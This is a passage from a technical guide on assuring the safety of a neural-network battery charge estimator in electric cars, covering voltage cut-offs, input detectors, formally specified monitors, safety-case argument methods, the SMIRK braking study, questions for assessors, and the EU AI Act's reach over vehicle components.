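The network that is 9 points low at −20 °C is a good test of the cut-off. Suppose a rested cell reaches 4.20 volts at 100 per cent charge and its voltage rises by 10 millivolts per point near full. During charging, the cell's resistance adds 10 millivolts to the measured voltage in a warm cell and 60 in a cold one.

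In a warm cell, the cut-off therefore acts when the rested voltage would be 4.19 volts, at 99 per cent charge. At −20 °C it acts at 4.14 volts, or 94 per cent. The network's estimate is then 85 per cent, so without the cut-off the controller would continue charging until the cell was at 104 per cent. The cut-off prevents this overcharge, and the cold makes it act early instead of late. When the network's estimate is correct, the cut-off stops charging the cold cell at 94 per cent instead of 95.

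The voltage cut-off does not help when the cell is in the middle of its charge range. Charging a cold cell too fast can deposit metallic lithium inside it, which may eventually cause a short circuit, and the risk grows as the cell fills. Suppose that at −20 °C the controller allows 10 amperes below 60 per cent charge and 5 amperes above it. If the component estimates 59 per cent for a cell that is actually at 68, the cell receives twice the current it should. The cut-off does not act because the cell's voltage is still well below 4.20 volts.

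Engineers have to rate this hazard separately. If it has an ASIL, the network still has a requirement at that ASIL, even though the QM(C) rating for overcharging is valid. They can remove the requirement by adding a programmed limit that allows only 5 amperes at −20 °C regardless of the estimate, but charging in the cold then takes longer.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A different kind of monitor looks at whether the network is working under conditions it was prepared for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types:

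- Operating-domain monitors check whether conditions are within the specified limits.
- Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs in the model's internal values or outputs that it is making an error.

Most operating-domain monitors apply written rules, so engineers can verify them. The others usually depend on statistics learned from data.

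The cold-weather case shows why checking the operating domain may not be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes regions inside the operating domain that the training data do not adequately cover. For the battery, −20 °C is such a region, and a monitor that uses the car's specified temperature range would let readings at that temperature through.

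A statistical detector could measure how many standard deviations a reading is from the training average. If the training temperatures average 22 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, a threshold of 3 standard deviations would flag everything below −8 °C. The network's error grows by 0.45 points per degree below zero, so its output is 3.6 points low at −8 °C and reaches a dangerous error of more than 5 points only below about −11 °C. The detector would flag all of those dangerous temperatures, but so would a rule that blocks charging below −8 °C, which a reviewer could check in seconds.

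Detectors are more useful for combinations of inputs, but their mistakes can be frequent. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, tested four of them at Infineon and Fraunhofer on a network that estimates an electric motor's rotor position from currents and voltages. Two detectors measure the distance from typical training inputs (Mahalanobis and diagonal distance), and two estimate how common similar inputs were in training (kernel density and histogram). The table shows roughly what share of inputs each detector flagged under the strongest disturbance:

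| Disturbance | Should the detector react? | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Yes | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | Yes | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Time shift | Yes | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Wrong gain | No, the network tolerates it | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |

The histogram detector caught all the noisy inputs but raised the most false alarms for wrong gain. The diagonal detector raised the fewest of those false alarms but missed nearly all the offsets and time shifts. Scholz and colleagues conclude that no single detector is enough and recommend adding system-level checks.

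Some detectors also flagged about 3 per cent of inputs with no disturbance. At that rate, a battery controller that makes 36,000 estimates an hour would get about 1,080 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require several flags in a row before the controller responds, but successive battery readings are so similar that a false alarm on one would often recur on the next.

An input's familiarity also does not determine whether it is safe. Even a well-tuned detector that receives only voltage, current and temperature cannot tell an aged cell from a new one any better than the network can.

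Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, propose monitoring safety directly by predicting where a vehicle will go and whether it will violate a safety specification. They tested their monitor on collisions in two car-racing case studies. A battery version could predict whether the cell will pass 4.20 volts in the next minute. It would need a good model of the cell, but would not have to check whether the network's inputs resembled its training data.

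### Monitors generated from formal specifications

Engineers can also write the monitor's rules in a formal language and generate the monitor's code from them. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) use signal temporal logic, which expresses rules about how signals change over time. Their tool turns each rule into a C or C++ monitor that watches the learned component's inputs and outputs.

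In a driving simulator test, the monitor checked a network that detects pedestrians. Its rule required a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the network failed 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1 per cent of the network's processor time.

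These results are promising, but the samples are small. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. By the same method, detecting 29 out of 31 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 79 to 99 per cent. They also judged the network by the same property that the monitor checks, which favours the monitor. In both cases that the monitor missed, the network classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered that mistake.

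A monitor on the battery estimate can have the same kind of gap. One rule might require the estimate's change over ten minutes to stay within 2 points of the change that the measured current explains. At a steady −20 °C, the estimate is always 9 points low but its changes match the current, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the cell warms from −20 to −10 °C within ten minutes, the error shrinks by 4.5 points and the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers would therefore need another rule to detect a constant error.

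Yang and Wang also suggest pairing a network in an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to, for example, ASIL B. Under Part 9, an ASIL D requirement can be split into B(D) and B(D), or into D(D) and QM(D). A monitor at B(D) therefore still leaves the network with a requirement of at least B(D), which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How tight to make the monitor

For errors in the middle of the range, the controller can compare the network's estimate *s* with a programmed estimate *B*, based on coulomb counting with voltage correction. Suppose *B* is always within 3 points of the true charge. If the monitor accepts the network's estimate only when

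$$s \ge B - 2$$

then an accepted estimate is at most 5 points low. But suppose the network is only 1 point low while *B* is 3 points high. Then *s* is 4 points below *B*, and the monitor rejects a good estimate. Widening the margin from 2 to 4 points prevents this, but an accepted estimate can then be 7 points low. The charging limit would have to fall from 95 to 93 per cent.

Correcting the estimate is gentler than rejecting it. The controller could use

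$$s' = \max(s,\; B - 2)$$

which is never more than 5 points low. In the same example, *s'* is 1 point high, so charging ends slightly early and nobody sees an alarm. This also limits the 9-point cold-weather error to 5 points across the whole range, as long as *B* stays within its 3 points in the cold.

However, *B* alone is never more than 3 points low, which is better than the 5 points guaranteed for the combination. If only *B* has ASIL C evidence, the engineers could use *B* alone to end charging and raise the limit to 97 per cent. They cannot raise it further based on the network's better accuracy, because nothing guarantees that accuracy. The network can still improve the range display, where an error has no safety consequence.

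The pattern works best when the dangerous region is far from normal operation, because the monitor can then act before harm occurs and still almost never intervene during normal operation. When the two regions are close, the supplier must either accept part of the risk or set the monitor so tightly that the network loses the performance it was chosen for.

Dario and colleagues use three measures that show this trade-off. Suppose the network's output is dangerously low in 100 of 10,000 test sessions, and the monitor stops 90 of those along with 300 safe ones. The 90 sessions count towards the monitor's safety gain, the 10 missed sessions are residual hazard, and the 300 needless stops are its availability cost. A supplier who reports only that the monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous sessions leaves out the needless stops, which might lead an owner to demand a software update that loosens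 the monitor.

### Generating code for the monitor

The argument from the qualified generator works much better for the monitor than for the network. Engineers can draw the cut-off as a small block diagram with a voltage comparison, a short delay and a command to open the switches. A reviewer can check the 4.20 volts against the cell's data sheet and trace each block to a requirement. These checks provide the evidence about the model that is missing for the network. The generator's qualification is also most useful here because the cut-off carries ASIL C.

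A monitor generated from temporal logic needs the same scrutiny. Its generator is a TI2 tool, because a translation error could leave the car without protection. Yang and Wang compare the generated monitor's outputs with a separate offline evaluation of the rules, which is a form of back-to-back testing. A supplier would still have to classify the tool for its own use.

If the same code generator and compiler are used for both the network and the cut-off, faults in either tool could affect both. One fault could reverse an inequality and disable the cut-off, and another in the same release could distort the network's estimate. Engineers should include both tools in the analysis of dependent failures and test the compiled cut-off on its own, just below and just above 4.20 volts. They could also build the cut-off as a comparator circuit, which needs neither tool.

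## Writing and assessing the safety case

The battery supplier may by now have a qualified generator, a test report on measured cells, some proofs and a voltage cut-off, produced by different teams. The safety case is the structured argument that connects them, so that somebody can judge whether together they make the car acceptably safe. Engineers should draft it before they have any evidence. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with the assurance argument and the AI safety requirements, followed by data and training. A supplier that works in this order learns that it needs measurements from cold cells early enough to buy a climate chamber.

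### The claims for the charge estimator

This is the argument about overcharging, with each claim supported by the ones indented beneath it (all numbers invented):

- The hazard is controlled: charging ends before the cell becomes dangerous.
  - The requirement on the network is right: with a charging limit of 95 per cent, an estimate at most 5 points low keeps the cell from passing full.
  - The learned function meets the requirement: in each permitted combination of conditions, it is more than 4.9 points low in at most 1 charging session in 1,000.
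  - The code matches the learned function to within 0.1 points.
    - The exported file matches the trained network.
    - The C code matches the exported file. **← Generator qualification supports this claim.**
    - The machine code matches the C code on the target processor.
  - The monitor catches the rest: the voltage cut-off ends charging when the estimate is dangerously low.
  - The assumptions hold in service: the cell type, sensor accuracy, temperatures and cell ages are those the engineers planned for.

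The code generator's qualification supports one of the three steps under one of the five main claims. Back-to-back tests could support that step instead, but without either, the argument has a gap. If the qualification is the only evidence, the other four main claims have no support.

The accuracy claim is a rate because the cut-off covers the sessions in which the network is inaccurate. Suppose the cut-off fails in one session in 100,000, independently of the network, and 100,000 cars each charge 200 times a year. If the network's output is dangerously low in 1 session in 1,000, both fail together about once every five years across the fleet. If the supplier has only 60 failure-free sessions for each combination of conditions, its tests cannot rule out a rate of 4.9 per cent, which would mean about ten joint failures a year.

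Each hazard needs its own argument. This one does not cover charging a cold, half-full cell too fast, for example.

### Argument patterns in ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers assurance arguments, including guidance on an argument's context, the categories of evidence and how to evaluate the result. Annex B adds an example argument pattern, which is a reusable outline that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The example includes assurance claim points, which mark places in the argument where readers need a separate reason for confidence.

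*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the University of York method, uses both. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in an argument pattern. The claim that a model meets its safety requirements has assurance claim points, where developers attach arguments that they managed the data and training properly. In the battery case, the argument about the data would have to explain how the laboratory checked its labels.

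Evidence about the generator fits into the verification stage. If developers test the model somewhere other than on the target system, they have to show that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the one in operation. Hawkins and colleagues include this claim but do not develop it, nor do they develop the claim that the formal model used in a proof represents the behaviour of the trained model. A supplier with a qualified generator can therefore fill a gap in AMLAS, but most of the method concerns requirements, data and tests that the generator's vendor cannot supply.

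AMLAS also assumes that the system's safety requirements have been correctly assigned to the component. The carmaker has to support that assumption in the safety case for the whole system. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a 2022 report from the ExamAI project, describes how a manufacturer can build its case on those of its suppliers through stated assumptions. The battery supplier might claim that the estimate is at most 5 points low if the voltage sensor is accurate to 5 millivolts. The carmaker then has to show that its sensor is still that accurate after ten years in a hot car.

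*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) criticises AMLAS for the effort needed to produce evidence, its reliance on manual work and its focus on development rather than operation. The last criticism matters less for a network whose weights stay fixed in the car, though the cells around it still age.

### Recording doubts with Assurance 2.0

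Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter way to write safety arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers look for reasons their own argument might be wrong, called defeaters, and record their answers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If an estimate is 7 points low in one charging session, that rebuts the claim that the estimate is never more than 5 points low. If developers discover that one meter supplied both the training labels and the test references, that undercuts the claim, because the accuracy results may be wrong even though no test has failed.

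Developers must either refute a defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that until they do, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. One open question about the meter would therefore leave the top claim unsupported, no matter how many sessions the network had passed.

This is harsh, but simply counting doubts can mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, which gives the number of resolved defeaters next to the total. The battery case would score 9|10 whether the remaining doubt concerned a minor gap in the laboratory's records or the lack of any cold measurements.

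Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Developers state any extra condition as a side-claim. The overcharge argument needs a side-claim that the network and the cut-off fail independently, because the calculated rate of one session every five years is wrong if they don't.

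They also divide the use of evidence into two steps, from "something measured" to "something useful", which works well for a tool certificate. Attaching the certificate completes only the first step, establishing that a certifier approved the generator. For the second, the supplier must show that it met the certificate's conditions, in order to establish that this project's C code matches its exported network.

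This approach does not fit learned components well. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and their paper mainly addresses conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands the battery network that well, although engineers can check its estimates at very closely spaced inputs. That kind of checking is infeasible for a network with 900 inputs, so the argument has to rest mostly on the monitor, which engineers do understand.

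A deductive argument can also omit a claim that nobody thought of. Chen and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check for this, and propose going through each phase of development under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the battery laboratory, "measurement" should lead someone to the reference meter and "environment" to the climate chamber. The headings are only prompts, so the result still depends on who uses them.

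### The SMIRK emergency braking study

Few safety cases for learned components are published, because companies keep them confidential. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They believed it was the first fully open case of its kind. The case predates ISO/PAS 8800 and follows AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence.

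In SMIRK, radar detects an object and a neural network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, an out-of-distribution detector, rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The team verified the component on 208,884 simulated images that it had not used in training:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the detector |
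|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network met its limit for false detections only with the detector, which also rejected many real pedestrians and raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. All three results are still within their limits, but a safety case that reported only the first row would hide this drawback.

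The averages also did not show that, with the detector, the component missed 226 of 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians, or 22 per cent. Borg and colleagues recorded the problem in a log of erroneous behaviour, which AMLAS requires so that engineers can design the rest of the system to allow for such errors. An assessor would still want to ask why there was no separate limit for partly hidden pedestrians.

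The team then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It began braking at the first possible moment in every scenario and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the learned component worked correctly, but the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which barely slowed from 16 metres per second before hitting them. The system never braked for the simple shapes that the testers used as false targets.

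Borg and colleagues argue that the component is safe within its narrow operating conditions, simulated rural roads. They did not show that the argument would hold in a real car. The simulator contained almost nothing except what the team put there, so the network's input had little variety in objects other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and the team accepted this as a threat to the study's validity. In a production safety case, an assessor needs that record to check that the testers were independent.

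SMIRK's software is written in Python, and the team expected a production version to use another language, such as C under the MISRA C rules. Someone moving it into a car could translate it with a qualified code generator. But the team expected the data and deployment stages to change most, and a generator would help with only part of deployment.

### Questions for the supplier

An assessor reviews the developers' work without repeating it, though Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors may commission independent analyses. These questions should help to decide where that is worthwhile:

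| Question | Answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| Which claim does the generator's certificate support? | "That the network is safe." |
| Are the weights in the car the ones you tested on measured cells? | "It's the same network," with no checksum. |
| Which conditions have the fewest tests? | "We have 1,878 sessions in total." |
| Where did the reference values for the tests come from? | "From the script that labelled the training data." |
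| What was the reference in the back-to-back tests? | "The exported file," if nobody compared that file with the trained network. |
| When did you set the pass limits? | "Once we saw what the network could achieve." |
| What does the estimate do at −20 °C? | "The network generalises well." |
| What can make the network and the cut-off fail together? | "Nothing, they are separate software." |
| Which weaknesses have you reported to the vehicle team? | "There aren't any." |
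| What would make you withdraw this version? | "We haven't had any complaints." |

The claim to have found no weaknesses is especially hard to believe, because even SMIRK's team found several in a much simpler simulated world. If an answer is vague, a small experiment can be more informative than another meeting. For example, the assessor could ask the supplier to charge one aged cell at −20 °C and compare the estimate with a reference meter. One session cannot show that the network is reliable, but a 9-point error would be enough to reveal a weakness.

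### Restating common claims accurately

In a safety case, "generated by an ASIL D qualified tool" describes the generator. The ASIL limits the projects in which engineers may use the tool under that qualification, and the network doesn't acquire an ASIL because the tool generated its code. An accurate statement would be: "We used a generator version that is qualified for translating these layers into C in projects up to ASIL D, and we met the conditions in its manual."

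"ISO 26262 certified AI" doesn't specify what was assessed. It could be the company's development process, the C code or a complete battery controller. It may also be a component developed for an assumed vehicle. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, explains that such components come with a safety manual listing constraints and activities for the integrator. A supplier could accurately write, "An assessor found that version 3 of this software meets the listed clauses of ISO 26262, under the conditions in its safety manual." Because the standard excludes nominal performance, the supplier should cite evidence of accuracy separately.

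A claim that a tool "supports ISO/PAS 8800 workflows" usually means that it produces records the user may need, such as test reports or links between requirements and data. The vendor should list these records and the clauses they relate to. The user still has to choose the tests, set the limits and explain the failures, because a tool can produce a complete report even when the dataset includes no cold cells.

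"Fully compliant with ISO 26262" is a stronger claim, if true, but ZVEI regards full compliance as typically the minimum for the state of the art in functional safety, and not generally enough for a safe product.

### Renewing the evidence after a change

Retraining gives the car a new learned function but leaves the generator as it was. A new generator version or quantisation setting does the reverse:

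| Change | Evidence that still stands | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Qualification of the generator and compiler, review of the C loops, tests of the cut-off | Data checks, accuracy and robustness tests, proofs, a back-to-back run with the new weights |
| New generator version | Data checks, tests and proofs on the trained network | Tool classification and qualification, back-to-back tests, running time and memory |
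| New quantisation setting | Tests and proofs on the unquantised network | Rounding and saturation checks, back-to-back tests, the error allowance |
| New compiler option | Tests on the trained network, generator qualification | Compiler evidence, tests on the target processor, running time |
| New version of PyTorch, same weights | Everything about the current release | Evidence about PyTorch, before the next training run |
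| Charging limit raised from 95 to 98 per cent | Generator and compiler evidence, the measurements themselves | The requirement, which falls from 5 points to 2, and the judgement of every test result against it |
| Different cell type | Generator and compiler qualification | Hazard analysis, requirement, data, training, tests and the cut-off voltage |

The division is not exact. After a change to coarser quantisation, tests of the original network remain useful only if its errors leave enough margin for the extra rounding error. Retraining changes the numbers the generator translates, so the first row includes a back-to-back run even though the generator's qualification still holds. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the whole deployment stage for every update of the component.

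Even without a software release, cells age and drivers take cars to colder places. Skoglund and colleagues call for continuous monitoring in service to check that the assumptions made during training still hold. In the battery case, the carmaker could record how often cars charge at temperatures or cell ages that the laboratory tests did not cover.

A cautious supplier would also release new weights in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. With 95 per cent prior confidence that a system has no critical faults, the same record makes another 10*n* hours without a critical failure likely. A manufacturer can therefore begin with a few vehicles and add more as experience accumulates. The battery supplier would first have to justify that 95 per cent confidence for the new weights. It should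 also make sure that some of the early cars go to countries other than Spain.

### Who decides what

A tool certifier decides whether a version of the generator is suitable for stated uses, usually without seeing the battery network. The functional safety assessor judges the item and recommends acceptance or rejection. The assessor must be independent of the development team, to a degree that depends on the ASIL. ZVEI describes a sequence in which colleagues review individual documents, auditors check that the company follows its processes, and the assessor uses both results to judge whether the project has achieved functional safety. The carmaker usually examines the work closely as well.

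In 2020 there was no established qualification scheme for these assessors, and carmakers neither required nor expected the assessors' companies to be accredited. According to ZVEI, the industry relied on experience and reputation. Carmakers should therefore ask whether an assessor has ever examined a dataset or a trained model. Someone who has reviewed C code for 20 years may correctly find no errors in the battery network's loops, but may not know how to assess its training data or learned weights.

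The type-approval authority decides whether a vehicle type meets the legal requirements for sale. ISO 26262 is not one of them, as ZVEI points out, although contracts with suppliers usually require it. For electric cars, UN Regulation No. 100 includes a test of overcharge protection. A battery can pass this test because its voltage cut-off works, even if the network's estimates are wrong, so type approval is not evidence that the network is accurate. After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer followed the state of the art, and compliance with ISO 26262 would then matter a great deal.

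The EU AI Act applies to vehicle components mostly indirectly. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as amended in July. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI systems in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the type-approval regulation for cars. The Act's detailed requirements on risk management, data and human oversight therefore do not apply directly to the battery network. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components under vehicle law.

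The battery network would probably count as a safety component, because the amended definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety, as well as those intended to prevent or reduce such risks. Under the recitals to the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), functions solely for user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation are not safety functions, and being built into a regulated product does not by itself give an AI system a safety function. A network that only feeds the range display would therefore probably fall outside the definition. Three new provisions narrowing the definition's scope start to apply on 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.
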